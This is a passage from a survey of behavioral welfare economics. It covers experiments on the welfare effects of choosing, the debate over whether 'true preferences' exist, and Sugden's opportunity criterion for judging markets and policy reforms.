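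The evidence so far suggests that people usually reject an inconsistency in their choices when they can easily see it and have no reason to defend it. They want to make the same choice each time they face the same two lotteries, and they don't want a lottery they turn down to affect their choice between the others. They usually reject circular choices too, at least when regret can't explain them. They more often keep choices that break rules about combining lotteries, but we can't yet tell how many of the people who do so understand and accept the inconsistency.

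Joe's choices are most like violations of the consistency rule, which nobody in the experiment dropped. He might therefore agree that he should make the same choice whichever dish is more prominent. But he could satisfy the rule by always taking cake or by always taking fruit, and which he settled on might depend on which dish was more prominent when he revised his choices. To test this, an experimenter would have to vary the display while people revised their choices and see whether they reached the same answer.

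### When choosing changes the outcome

A person may also make a choice she would never revise, yet be better off if someone else chose differently for her. Bernheim had earlier illustrated this possibility with the man who splits money equally to avoid feeling guilty, and Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) tested it in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*. They prove that, without further assumptions, even choices between menus, or between menus of menus, cannot show whether someone is in this position.

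Their experiment therefore combined choices with reports of feelings. In 2021, 2,800 people completed it online, and the main analysis covers 2,365 of them. Each participant faced seven versions of a choice between two ways of dividing money with a partner. In one version, the participant could take $2 and give the partner $2, or take $4 and leave the partner with nothing. In other rounds, a computer picked the division. After each decision, participants rated the guilt, pride, fairness, unfairness, financial satisfaction, happiness and overall satisfaction they associated with the outcome.

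Bernheim and colleagues used people's choices to estimate how much each feeling mattered to them. For example, if people often gave up money to avoid outcomes they associated with guilt, guilt received a large negative weight. The researchers then applied these weights to the feelings people reported when the computer decided, and converted the results into dollars.

Participants valued a less equal division $1.03 less on average when they chose it themselves than when the computer assigned it. For the more equal divisions, the difference was only $0.37. The advantage of the more equal division was therefore greater when people chose for themselves, by $0.80 on average across all participants. A planner who relied on those choices would overstate the share of people who were better off receiving the more equal division from someone else. The overstatement ranged from 7 percent to more than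 15 percent, depending on the version.

The experiment also cast doubt on a common way to measure how much people dislike a decision, which is to see how much they would accept to avoid it. For the choice between $2 each and $4 for oneself, this method put the value of taking part at $4.11, compared with $5.01 under the method based on feelings. People felt worse about taking a payment to avoid the decision than about receiving the same amount from the computer. Having the option to avoid the decision also made taking part less pleasant.

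Guilt, unfairness and financial satisfaction helped predict people's choices even after Bernheim and colleagues accounted for happiness and overall satisfaction. People therefore seem to want things that neither rating fully captures.

This method makes the strong assumptions that people ultimately care about their own mental states, including feelings about what happens to others, and that the seven ratings cover the feelings that matter. It also assumes that a given feeling matters as much when the computer decides as when the participant does. Bernheim and colleagues found some support for the last assumption, since weights estimated from games in which people could avoid the decision accurately predicted their choices in games in which they could not. But people had a choice in both kinds of game, so the test did not cover decisions made by the computer. The amounts of money were also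 small. Finally, the method treats people's choices between combinations of feelings as correct, so it would not detect a mistake about which feelings are worth having.

The findings do not imply that people are generally better off when someone else decides. In separate surveys, Bernheim and colleagues asked about regular reminders to deal with important decisions and larger penalties for early withdrawals from retirement savings. People expected to feel better and benefit more if participation were voluntary than if it were compulsory. Their choices could not fully reveal the value of this freedom, because people who choose whether to have a choice are already making one.

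## The dispute over whether true preferences exist, 2016–2026

When people revise a choice after learning more, an economist has some evidence that the first choice was a mistake. Economists who try to recover true preferences make a stronger assumption, that a person who made no errors would rank her options the same way in every context. In their 2016 critique, Infante and colleagues argue that there is no general reason to believe this. They call the attempt to reconstruct such rankings "preference purification", a term from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who had defended the practice in 2012.

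In the critics' view, purification treats each person as if she had a rational agent inside a psychological shell. The inner agent reasons perfectly and knows what it wants, but the shell distorts its wishes before they become choices. The critics accept that no economist believes this literally, but they argue that purification works only if people can form consistent rankings through error-free reasoning, as the inner agent does.

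### A perfect reasoner in the cafeteria

The argument has seven steps:

1. People's choices sometimes vary with features, such as the display in a cafeteria, that have no bearing on what is good for them.
2. Economists who call some of these choices mistakes need a standard. They use what the person would choose with full attention and information, unlimited reasoning ability and complete self-control.
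3. This standard helps only if her error-free choices do not also vary with the display. Otherwise the cafeteria director still can't tell which arrangement is better for her.
4. The standard must also express the person's own judgment. A director who simply followed a nutrition table could not claim to make her customers better off by their own lights.
5. Correct reasoning would therefore have to lead from each person's own judgments to one ranking that holds in every context.
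6. Nobody has shown that it does. Correct reasoning may leave two options unranked, and a person who then follows his inclination makes no error, even if the inclination varies with the display.
7. A choice that varies with context is therefore not in itself evidence of a mistake, and there may be no true preference behind it.

The fourth step matters because libertarian paternalists promise to help people by those people's own standards. Infante and colleagues compare this with a parent limiting a two-year-old's chocolate. The parent may be right about the child's diet, but the child really does want the chocolate and would enjoy it, so wanting it is not a mistake in reasoning.

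Infante and colleagues illustrate the sixth step by inventing SuperReasoner, a counterpart to Joe, the customer who takes whichever of cake and fruit is more prominent. SuperReasoner has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, and he knows every published fact. He is otherwise the same as Joe, including in his feelings. He knows exactly how the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If a formula existed for combining these facts into a verdict, he could calculate the result, but they know of no argument that such a formula exists.

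Suppose that SuperReasoner cannot determine which dish is better for him, all things considered, but still feels drawn to the one at the front of the display. He has enough self-control to resist the cake if he had concluded that the fruit was better, but he hasn't. Infante and colleagues believe he would break no principle of sound reasoning by taking the cake today and the fruit tomorrow, when the fruit is at the front.

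The example shows that inconsistent choices need not involve error, although it doesn't prove that any real person's reasoning runs out in this way. An economist who infers error from inconsistency therefore needs a further reason to think that an error occurred.

One possible reply is that a perfectly rational person would rank all his options, perhaps because traders could exploit him as a money pump if he did not. Infante and colleagues answer that someone who refuses every exchange is also safe from money pumps, although no single ranking explains his behavior. Even if rationality did require SuperReasoner to rank the options, he would have to do so arbitrarily, as if by tossing a coin, and the director would not learn from his ranking what Joe prefers.

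Another reply is that the inner rational agent might be System 2, the slow, reflective kind of thinking that Kahneman and others distinguish from the fast, automatic System 1. Infante and colleagues doubt this because, in this theory, System 2 evolved later and mostly helps with problems that System 1 cannot easily solve, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to rank every option on its own.

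### An error that could have gone the other way

A careful reasoner can remove an inconsistency in his choices without discovering a preference he already had, as a famous example shows. The economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that many people make in a way that conflicts with expected utility theory, which values a gamble by multiplying the utility of each prize by its probability and adding the results. The statistician Leonard Savage, who had set out axioms for the theory, made the same conflicting choices. He then rewrote the gambles as a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

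| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Savage had preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. But tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in Gambles 1 and 2, and the same in Gambles 3 and 4, so under his axioms they should not affect either choice. On tickets 1 to 11, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 is identical to Gamble 4. He should therefore prefer either Gambles 1 and 3 or Gambles 2 and 4.

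To decide which, he asked himself whether he would give up a gift of $500,000 for a 10 in 11 chance of $2,500,000. He would not, so he switched to Gamble 3 and felt that he had corrected an error.

Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this kind of reflection, but they point out that Savage had simply consulted his inclination in a third situation and used it to overrule one of the other two. Someone who felt surer about preferring Gamble 4 could have revised the first choice instead and been just as consistent. Similarly, when people in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment changed their choices to fit a rule, that was evidence that they accepted the rule, but not that they had held the resulting preference all along.

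Formal methods of purification face this difficulty too. Han Bleichrodt, Jose-Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker (2001) consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, using the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. They fit a model in which people give probabilities more or less weight than expected utility theory does. For example, the step from a 99 to a 100 percent chance may count for more than the step from 10 to 11 percent, which would explain Allais's result. They then remove this weighting, along with any special aversion to losses, and choose the treatment that ranks highest in the corrected model.

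Infante and colleagues ask what error the correction removes. People who face Allais's problem choose as if they had misjudged the probabilities, but they know them because the question states them. If they were asked the probability of an outcome right after reading that it was 1 percent, they would say 1 percent.

The doctor still has to choose something, and Infante and colleagues allow her to use the method if she describes it differently. An economist who maps unemployment has to assign one home to each job seeker, although some people have two homes and others have none. The economist makes the data fit the model without claiming that everyone really has one home. In the same way, the doctor could regularize her patient's answers without claiming to have found his true preferences, but she couldn't then claim that his original answers were mistakes.

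### Joe in front of the mirror

Hausman replied in the same journal in 2016. He agreed that people do not contain inner rational agents, but denied that purification needs them. Suppose that Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks we can conclude from these facts about Joe's psychology that health and appearance matter more to him than sweets do, and that he would be better off with the fruit.

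In *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) answer by adding detail to Joe's story. Joe cares about his health and appearance, but also about small pleasures. He values sticking to resolutions, but thinks there is a place for spontaneity. When he sees his waistline in the mirror, he regrets eating the cake. When he is hungry in the cafeteria and has too little money for cake, he regrets having to eat the fruit. Hausman counts only the first regret as evidence of what Joe really wants, and he needs a reason for doing so.

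If Joe's view of what matters depends on where he is, his view of which setting shows his true self probably does too, so asking him may not settle the question. Infante and colleagues conclude that anyone who sides with Joe at the mirror must assume that Joe in the cafeteria has a hidden capacity to reach the same verdict. This capacity is all they mean by an inner rational agent.

Hausman also suggested measuring preferences in experiments that present the options without bias. It is hard to say which presentation is unbiased. An experimenter can ask someone to choose between two options, or ask how much money each is worth to her and compare the amounts. Neither method is obviously biased, yet for some pairs of options people tend to choose one and put a higher value on the other.

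Hausman accepts that true preferences may be hard to discover and that steering people toward them may fail to respect their autonomy. Infante and colleagues argue that often there may be nothing to discover. Their filled-in story supports this for the Joe they describe, but it is weaker for a Joe who regrets the cake except during the few minutes when he is hungry at the counter. We might reasonably treat that pattern as evidence that the cake is a mistake, even without a complete theory of correct reasoning.

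### Desires instead of preferences

In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2021) accepts much of the critique but thinks part of behavioral welfare economics survives it. She first asks whether true preferences are supposed to be attitudes people actually have or attitudes they would have under better conditions.

If people actually have true preferences, everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against her own better judgment. This is hard to believe of people who make Allais's choices, since most of them see nothing wrong with what they chose. If true preferences are instead hypothetical, they may have little to do with what the person wants now. Thoma imagines a person who would have no wish to read if she already knew everything. That would not make reading useless to her while she is still ignorant.

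Thoma's solution is to measure welfare by people's desires, which she treats as more basic than their preferences. Like Bernheim, she thinks that people form preferences only when they have to choose. A customer arrives at the cafeteria with desires about features of the snacks, such as taste, health and price. These desires determine her ends, and her preference is a judgment about which snack serves them best. That judgment can be wrong by her own standards. For example, a vegetarian with a sweet tooth might avoid a mince pie because he does not know that it is sweet and contains no meat. An economist can call this a mistake without assuming that he has a perfectly rational inner self.

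But desires may not settle every choice. Suppose one snack is healthy and tasty but expensive, another is tasty and cheap but unhealthy, and a third is cheap and healthy but bland. A customer who wants all three qualities may have no precise view of how much health is worth in taste or money. Thoma therefore agrees with the critics that economists should not attribute a complete ranking to people who choose inconsistently. Such a ranking would often be more precise than the desires it is meant to reflect. An economist who relied on it might stop a customer from taking something that was not against her interests.

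The critics had also counted Bernheim and Rangel among the purifiers, because their relation P* ranks two options only when a person's choices between them do not conflict. The critics see no reason why welfare should be independent of context if choice depends on it. Thoma replies that P* makes sense as a measure of how well options serve a person's desires. If a person chooses one option over another in every context, it probably serves their desires better however they weigh them. If their choice varies, each choice may reflect a permissible weighing, so none has to be an error, and P* leaves the pair unranked.

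This is a good defense of P*, but it makes consistent choices only presumptive evidence. Someone may misjudge the means to her ends in the same way every time. Thoma would let economists overrule a choice when they have clear evidence of such a misunderstanding, and she recognizes that this is still a kind of paternalism. She asks why we should defer to people who are wrong about what is good for them but not to people who are wrong about how to get it.

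### Coherence, causes and informed preferences

Other defenders of purification avoid assuming an inner agent by defining rationality without reference to a process of reasoning. On this view, a person is rational if her attitudes fit together, whatever produced them. It is incoherent, for example, to intend to reach a goal and believe that doing so requires a step that is up to you, but not intend to take that step. A person's purified preferences are those she would have if her attitudes were coherent but otherwise as close as possible to her actual ones. This definition does not require a perfect reasoner inside her, because it makes no claim about how her mind works.

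In Hausman's example, Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires taking fruit instead of cake, knows that the choice is up to him, and still intends to take the cake. We could make him coherent by changing his last intention, so that he prefers fruit, or by removing his intention to stay healthy, so that he can still take the cake. Either way we change one attitude, so neither version is obviously closer to the real Joe.

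Defenders of this approach suggest breaking such ties with widely shared beliefs about welfare, such as the belief that health is usually good for people. They treat preferences as evidence of welfare, not as what welfare consists of, so they can also use evidence from other sources. This may lead to sensible advice, but it means giving up the claim that Joe's own attitudes determine the answer.

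Another reply is that economists should find out why a choice varies with context before deciding whether to correct it. If Joe takes the cake because he did not notice the fruit at the back, the display has kept him from considering an option, and we have some reason to overrule his choice. If he sees both dishes and is torn between health and pleasure, we have much less reason to do so. If this reply is right, the critique rules out treating all such choices as errors, but economists could still use true preferences as a standard when a choice clearly results from a mistake.

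The critique also bears on the broader philosophical view that a person's welfare consists in getting what she would prefer if she were well informed. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli defends such theories against objections including the one from inner rational agents. He treats that objection separately from the objection that economists could not feasibly reconstruct informed preferences. The distinction is useful because a theory of what welfare is can be true even if nobody can apply it. Such a theory also need not rank every pair of options. It could hold that the mince pie is better for the vegetarian, who is missing a relevant fact, but that neither cake nor fruit is better for SuperReasoner, who knows all the relevant facts.

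The replies therefore limit the critique but do not refute its central claim. They show that economists can identify some mistakes and defend an incomplete ranking without assuming an inner rational agent. None shows that correct reasoning leads everyone to a complete ranking that is the same in every context. A conflict between two choices does not by itself show that either is wrong, so economists who want to overrule one of them need evidence about that particular choice.

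### Choices that people confirm

One source of such evidence is the person herself. In *Which choices merit deference?*, Ferreira proposes that economists rely only on confirmed choices, which are choices that a person says, when her welfare is being assessed, she would want herself to repeat. This is a middle position. Like the purifiers, Ferreira sets some choices aside, but he lets the person say which ones and does not try to reconstruct what she would want if she made no errors.

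His example is Norah, who chooses an apple for next week but takes a Snickers bar when the time comes. In Read and van Leeuwen's experiment, between 62 and 82 percent of those who had chosen a healthy snack in advance switched to an unhealthy one when they could choose again just before eating. P* does not rank Norah's snacks. An economist who trusts only calm deliberation would probably say that the apple is better for her. Ferreira would ask Norah, and if she now says that she would want to take the Snickers in both situations, he counts it as better for her at this point, by her own judgment.

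People can distinguish what they would do from what they would want themselves to do. Ferreira cites a 2012 study in which Daniel Benjamin and colleagues gave 929 people hypothetical choices, such as between a job with more sleep and one with more pay. The researchers asked each person what she thought she would choose, and then what she would want herself to choose. The two answers differed in 28 percent of 7,302 cases.

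Ferreira gives three reasons for trusting the second kind of answer. It helps separate preferences that match a person's view of her own good from those that do not. It reflects parts of well-being that a choice may miss, such as living by one's values and avoiding regret. And he thinks respecting people's sovereignty means respecting the choices they want others to respect, which may not be all the choices they make. A government could use such answers to aim an anti-smoking nudge only at smokers who say they would like to quit.

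An obvious problem for this proposal is that Joe may disown his choice of cake if an economist questions him at the mirror, but confirm it if she questions him in the cafeteria. Ferreira regards confirmed choices as a fallible guide and accepts that framing can affect what people report. He wants reports that are honest, informed, reflective and robust to trivial changes in context. These conditions are reasonable, but they bring back the original question, now about reports instead of choices. When a person's choices vary, the method can settle which of them to count only if her view of them stays the same. Experiments could investigate how many people's views vary too.

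### Three values that come apart

Much of the disagreement comes from principles that economists never had to separate in standard welfare economics. The first, normative individualism, ties a person's welfare to her own choices: x is better for her than y if she chooses x over y in every context, and x cannot be better for her if she never chooses it over y. The second, context-independence, holds that the ranking of options by her welfare is the same in every context. Consumer sovereignty, defined strictly, holds that her choices in each context determine the ranking in that context.

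| Principle | If Joe takes fruit under both displays | If Joe takes whichever dish is at the front |
|---|---|---|
| Normative individualism | Fruit is better for him | Either dish could be better for him |
| Context-independence | The same dish is better under both displays | The same dish is better under both displays |
| Consumer sovereignty | Fruit is better for him | Cake is better when it is at the front, and fruit when it is |

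In the first case, the other two principles follow from normative individualism. Fruit is better because Joe always chooses it, so the ranking never changes and always matches his choices. In the second case, the other two principles contradict each other, and normative individualism cannot resolve the conflict because Joe chooses each dish in some context.

Thaler and Sunstein give up consumer sovereignty in such cases, while Sugden gives up context-independence. Bernheim and Rangel avoid the conflict by not ranking the dishes. None of these decisions follows from data about Joe, though there may be good reasons for each.

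Some economists propose to keep normative individualism but weaken consumer sovereignty to a principle of consumer autonomy. Under this principle, we may treat a person's choice as a guide to her welfare only if she knows about every feature of the context that is influencing her. If a shopper buys more because of a scent that she doesn't realize is affecting her, we cannot assume that her purchase shows what is good for her, because she might reject the influence if she noticed it.

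Knowing what influences a choice is necessary for autonomy but not sufficient. A gambling addict may know exactly how a casino's lights and sounds affect him and still be unable to resist them. Supporters of consumer autonomy therefore add the condition that the person should accept the influence. SuperReasoner meets both conditions if he knows that the display determines his choices and does not mind. We would then defer to his choices even though they vary, so following this principle, like following consumer sovereignty, means giving up a fixed ranking.

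In practice, this means telling people what is influencing them rather than guessing what they would choose without the influence. The director could put up a sign explaining that customers tend to take what is at the front, which would help anyone who wants to resist the effect. But the principle is mainly useful for identifying when to distrust a choice, and offers little guidance on what to do for someone who fails the test. Whether Joe accepts the influence of the display may also depend on how hungry he is when we ask.

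### Can welfare economics be neutral?

In *The Hidden Objectivism of Revealed-Preference Welfare Economics*, Kolmar (2026) extends the criticism from purification to every method that infers welfare from behavior. These methods appeal to economists because they seem to require no view about what people ought to value. Kolmar argues that this neutrality is impossible because behavior leaves welfare undetermined in five respects, which economists can resolve only by taking a position on what people ought to care about and what counts as welfare.

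Three of the problems are familiar: how to divide the world into options, which rule turns preferences into choices, and how satisfying a preference affects what a person experiences. Kolmar adds the problem that people often have no experience of a new option when they choose it.

He concludes that no version of the revealed-preference approach can be both neutral and definite enough to rank people's options. P*, for example, often fails to rank anything, and even so it depends on the judgment that the display is irrelevant to Joe's welfare.

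Kolmar also defends a stronger claim, which he calls the collapse thesis. Economists present these methods as subjectivist, meaning that a person's own attitudes determine what is good for her. Kolmar argues that every version is objectivist in practice, because its background assumptions include claims about what is good for her regardless of her attitudes.

The first claim is easier to accept than the second. An economist who ignores the display does make an assumption that Joe's choices cannot justify. But the assumption may be about what Joe cares about, and she could check it by asking him whether he minds where the cake stands. If he says that he does not, her judgment rests on his attitudes after all. His answer could still depend on how she asks, and she would then need a reason of her own for trusting one answer over another. In that case, Kolmar's argument is much the same as the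 critique of the inner rational agent.

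## Opportunity as a standard for markets and policy, 2012–2026

An economist who measures people's welfare by their choices needs a reason to trust some choices over others when those choices conflict. Sugden's opportunity criterion doesn't require one, because it concerns what people can get, not whether it is good for them. In 2004, Sugden applied the criterion to people who exchange goods they already have. He later extended it to people whose preferences change over time, strengthened it, and made it part of a general argument for markets.

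### Trading with one's later self

McQuillin and Sugden (2012), in *How the market responds to dynamically inconsistent preferences*, study an economy in which people can store goods from one period to the next. Sugden, in *Paternalism and entrepreneurship*, explains their result with a simple case. Many identical consumers each start with one unit of wine and one unit of money, which stands for everything else they might consume. In period 1, each consumer ranks outcomes by

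0.5[0.75 ln(m₁) + 0.25 ln(w₁)] + 0.5[0.75 ln(m₂) + 0.25 ln(w₂)]

where m and w are the amounts of money and wine he consumes in each period. He cares more about money than wine and expects this to continue. But in period 2 he wants wine more than he expected, and ranks outcomes by

0.25 ln(m₂) + 0.75 ln(w₂)

The table compares an economy that contains only these consumers with one that also contains profit-seeking traders who can predict the change.

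| | Price of wine, period 1 | Price of wine, period 2 | Consumption in period 1 | Consumption in period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without traders | 1/3 | 3 | 0.5 money, 0.5 wine | 0.5 money, 0.5 wine |
| With traders | 1 | 1 | 0.75 money, 0.25 wine | 0.25 money, 0.75 wine |

Without traders, wine costs nine times as much in period 2 as in period 1. Traders can profit by buying it in period 1 and selling it in period 2, and competition between them makes the two prices equal. Each consumer then sells half a unit of wine in period 1 and buys half a unit back in period 2 at the same price. In effect, he trades with his later self through the traders.

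By his original ranking, the traders have left him worse off, since the period 1 formula gives –0.69 for what he consumes without them and –0.84 for what he consumes with them. Sugden avoids this conclusion by giving each self its own area of responsibility. The first self decides what to consume in period 1 and how much money and wine to pass on, and the second decides what to do with whatever it receives. If we judge the first self only by what it consumes and passes on, using its own tastes for both, its score rises from –0.69 to –0.56. The second self's score rises by the same amount. Both selves therefore gain, but only because the definition excludes any wish the first self may have about how much wine the second drinks.

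McQuillin and Sugden prove that, in economies of this kind, the market does not deprive consumers of anything that others would willingly have supplied. Suppose a consumer complains that the market kept him from a combination of goods that he would have wanted at each moment of choice. Since he could already trade freely at market prices, that combination must be worth more than what he started with. The people on the other side of his trades would then have to end up with goods worth less than what they started with. They could do better at market prices, so nobody would have agreed to the trades.

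### The strong criterion

The original criterion considers only combinations of trades for the whole population. It does not protect a smaller group whose members might want to trade among themselves. In 2017, Sugden proposed the Strong Opportunity Criterion, which covers every group. A regime satisfies it if it meets two conditions:

1. The trades that people actually choose from their opportunity sets are feasible in combination.
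2. For every group of people, and every combination of trades that is feasible within that group but that the regime does not allow, at least one member's opportunity set contains a trade that dominates her part of the combination.

A combination is feasible within a group if the members' gains and losses of each good add up to zero, so they need nothing from outsiders. As before, a dominating trade gives the person the same goods and more money. If the group is the whole population, the second condition is the same as in the original criterion.

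A group can also consist of one person. Alone, she can only keep what she has, so the regime must let her do that or offer her the same goods and more money. Suppose a government takes £1 from Ann, gives it to Ben, and then lets both trade freely at a market-clearing price. This satisfies the original criterion but fails the strong one because Ann cannot keep her pound. The regime would pass if an economist instead counted what Ann and Ben own after the transfer as their starting point. The strong criterion therefore protects people's starting holdings without specifying what those should be.

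The strong criterion resembles the core, an older idea from the theory of exchange. An outcome is in the core if no group could make its members better off by trading only among themselves. Economists must know people's preferences to apply this test. Sugden instead considers trades that the members might conceivably want, and he assumes only that more money is always desirable.

### Why large economies need a single price

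In a single-price regime, each good has one price in money, and everyone can make any trade that balances at those prices or get the same goods on better terms. Sugden proves that every market-clearing single-price regime satisfies the strong criterion. The proof for the original criterion carries over because the gains and losses of each good cancel out within any group, just as in the whole population.

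Other regimes can satisfy the strong criterion in a small economy. Suppose Ann and Ben each own some apples and some money. Ann can buy apples at £1 each or sell them at £2, while Ben can buy them only at £2 and sell them only at £1. Ben chooses to buy a few apples and Ann chooses to sell him the same number, so the market clears at £2.

This seems unfair to Ben, but it meets the criterion. He would like to buy an apple from Ann for £1.50, but she can already sell it for £2. He would also like to sell her one for £1.50, but she can already buy it for £1. The regime forbids both trades, but in each case Ann has an option that dominates her side of the trade.

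Suppose each person now has an exact copy. Ben's copy, Bill, has the same holdings, faces the same prices and chooses in the same way. If Bill sold Ben an apple for £1.50, Bill would get 50p more than the regime offers him, and Ben would pay 50p less. The regime does not allow this trade and offers neither of them an option that dominates it, so the regime now fails. It would fail with any gap between the two prices, because Ben and Bill could always agree on a price inside the gap.

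Sugden's second theorem generalizes the example. If a regime satisfies the strong criterion however many times the economy is copied, it must be market-clearing and as close as we like to a single-price regime. This parallels a result about the core that Francis Edgeworth conjectured in 1881 and Gerard Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved in 1963.

The first theorem shows that competitive markets meet this standard, and the second shows that, in a large economy, only arrangements close to competitive markets do. Both apply to an economy in which people only exchange private goods, and neither guarantees that market-clearing prices exist. Standard proofs that such prices exist rely on consistent preferences, which Sugden does not assume. He instead proves their existence from assumptions about how people's purchases respond to prices, which he can defend only as plausible generalizations about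 behavior.

### Advice for citizens instead of planners

Sugden's book *The Community of Advantage* (2018) develops his contractarian approach into a fuller argument for markets. Fumagalli's *Preferences versus opportunities* (2022) quotes Sugden's aim of assessing policies "from the several viewpoints of individual members of society", considered as people who might agree to them. An economist who takes this approach has to give Ann a reason to accept a policy from her own viewpoint, so it isn't enough that Ben would gain more than she would lose.

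The argument starts from the principle that each person, as she sees it, is better off with more opportunity than with less. If Ann regards her future choices as her own, she can accept this without knowing what she will want next year. She can't expect other people to supply whatever she wants for nothing, but she can reasonably ask for the chance to make any exchange that others would also be willing to make. Everyone else can ask for the same, and competitive markets give it to all of them. An economist can therefore recommend markets to each person separately, without adding up their welfare.

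The answer to Charlie's complaint is of this kind. It is that nobody was willing to take the other side of the trades he wanted, not that his loss served the general good.

The argument is weaker for someone who has little to trade. She can agree that trading makes her better off and still reject the initial distribution of property. Sunstein, whom Fumagalli also quotes, doubts more generally that economists can identify any social institution that everyone has an interest in accepting.

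### Learning new preferences

Even people who own enough to benefit from trade may not want Sugden's kind of opportunity above all. Schubert argued in 2015 that they also want to develop their preferences. He proposed judging institutions by whether people can try out and learn new preferences, rather than by whether they can satisfy the ones they happen to have. This could justify some limits on choice, because a person may learn more if she is not overwhelmed by options or carried away by a passing emotion. *Taking psychology seriously*, which draws on a psychological theory of motivation, similarly treats Sugden's criterion as a step in the right direction but argues that it uses too little psychology.

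Sugden replies with a choice between two shops. A supermarket sells everything you usually buy at reasonable prices, along with a wide range of other products. A specialist shop sells a few unusual products you have never tried. If learning new preferences mattered most, you should do your weekly shopping at the specialist shop. Most people would choose the supermarket, so Sugden concludes that learning can at most supplement ordinary opportunity. Markets also let people learn new preferences, since they can buy any unfamiliar product if they are willing to pay what it costs to supply.

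Sugden also questions the evidence that too much choice is harmful. In Iyengar and Lepper's jam experiment, shoppers who could sample 24 jams were less likely to buy one than those who could sample six. He points out that later research did not replicate this result, and that Walmart and Amazon have succeeded by offering enormous ranges. Their success shows that customers like having the range, though some may still find choosing tiring.

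The supermarket example is convincing for groceries, where buying the usual things today does not make it harder to try something new tomorrow. It is less convincing for products that change the buyer. A teenager who starts smoking is free to try other pleasures later, but her addiction may leave her less able to enjoy them or to stop. Sugden thinks people who want to escape addiction usually worry more about disease than about losing chances to learn. That may be true, but fear of disease is also a reason to want a restriction.

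### Sellers who create the desire

Some sellers prompt customers to want a product instead of waiting for them to want it. In their book *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein describe two stands on opposite sides of a walkway at O'Hare Airport in Chicago, one selling fruit and yoghurt and the other selling cinnamon buns. A traveler sets out for the fruit, but the smell of baking draws her to the buns. They describe her as having a farsighted Planner, who wants the fruit, and a shortsighted Doer, who gives in to the smell.

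Sugden compares the bun seller with the owner of a seaside café. In his example, he plans on Friday to spend Saturday on jobs around the house. The café owner sees a good weather forecast, expects people to change their plans and come to the beach, and orders extra crab. On Saturday he goes to the beach after all and is glad to find that she still has crab sandwiches. Both sellers ignore what their customers plan and prepare for what they will want when they arrive, but hardly anyone would object to the café owner doing this.

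The bun seller not only predicts her customers' wishes but also spreads the smell to attract them. Sugden replies that this is just another nudge. Those who object to it presumably think the Planner's preference is the traveler's true one, and they need a reason for thinking so. He and his co-authors made the same point about Joe at the mirror.

Sugden applies the same reasoning to a bridge whose owner charges higher tolls to people who are willing to pay more. The French engineer Jules Dupuit, who described such a scheme in 1844, noted that merchants who charge different prices set traps for the buyer's vanity and credulity. Sugden accepts that the owner may take advantage of people's changeable willingness to pay. He thinks the scheme roughly succeeds in giving people what they want and will pay for at the time, as long as a regulator keeps total revenue in line with costs.

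This defense works best when the customer knows what she is getting. The traveler knows she is buying a bun, and she may be right to enjoy it. But suppose an energy supplier hides its cheapest tariff so well that a customer pays £100 more for the same electricity. Formally, the criterion still counts the cheap tariff as part of her opportunity set, even if she could never find it. Fumagalli cites Bernheim's point that measures of actual and perceived opportunities can diverge. Economists who rely on the criterion therefore have to decide how easy an option must be to find before it counts as an opportunity. If hidden tariffs do not count, the criterion can support rules that make prices easier to compare.

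The traveler's case also changes if she knows her own weakness and wants help with it. Sugden had earlier replied to Schubert that few people want others to restrain them. Fumagalli thinks people often restrict their own future options, and that the criterion cannot treat this as responsible behavior. He quotes Malte Dold and Schubert, who compare Sugden's responsible agent to "a faceless being that stumbles through life".

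Surveys and experiments can show how many people want such restraint. In the study by Benjamin and colleagues, people often expected to choose something other than what they would want themselves to choose, which suggests that such conflicts are common. But someone who wishes she would choose the fruit may not want a law against selling buns at airports. Sugden thinks the important question is whether people want such laws, because his criterion is meant for public policy. It still allows the traveler to ask a friend to steer her past the buns.

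### Reforms that take some opportunities away

The criterion is also difficult to apply to reforms that add some options and remove others. A person's opportunity set clearly grows if it keeps every option she had and adds another that she might want. The old set is then nested in the new one. Sugden does not try to rank opportunity sets when neither is nested in the other, but most reforms produce such sets.

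Suppose Ann and Ben live in a country that has no foreign trade. Both own apples and money, the price of an apple is £1, and Ben buys 10 apples from Ann. The country then opens its borders, and foreign demand raises the price to £1.50. Ben can now sell apples for more, but he also has to pay more to buy them, so neither his old opportunity set nor his new one contains the other. Both regimes satisfy the strong criterion among the people who are allowed to trade in them, so the criterion doesn't settle whether Ben should welcome the change.

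Crettez (2022), in *On Sugden's normative economics and the comparison of non-nested opportunity sets*, proposes a test for such reforms. A reform is acceptable if everyone can still make the trade they chose before it and the new regime satisfies a version of the strong criterion. Crettez shows that a government can open its borders in this way if it compensates people for the change in prices. Each person receives

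transfer = (new price – old price) × quantity bought before the reform

where a quantity sold counts as negative. If there are several goods, the government adds up the amounts for all of them.

Ben receives 50p for each of his 10 apples, or £5, and Ann pays £5. Ben can buy 10 apples for £15, which costs him £10 after the transfer. Ann can sell 10 for £15, which leaves her with £10 after the transfer. Both amounts are the same as before. The transfers always add up to zero within the country, because residents bought as much from each other as they sold.

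Ben still loses some options. Before the reform he could have bought 20 apples for £20, and now they would cost him £25 after the transfer. Crettez answers that Ben could have chosen this option before and did not, so he should take responsibility for passing it up.

This test is a practical way to compare reforms, but it fits awkwardly with Sugden's reason for valuing opportunity. Sugden values options that a person has never used, because she may want them later. Ben bought only 10 apples last month, but he may want 20 next month. If his purchases depend on how the shop displays its apples, the display will also affect which of his options the reform protects. The test therefore uses past choices, including inconsistent ones, to determine which opportunities people must keep.

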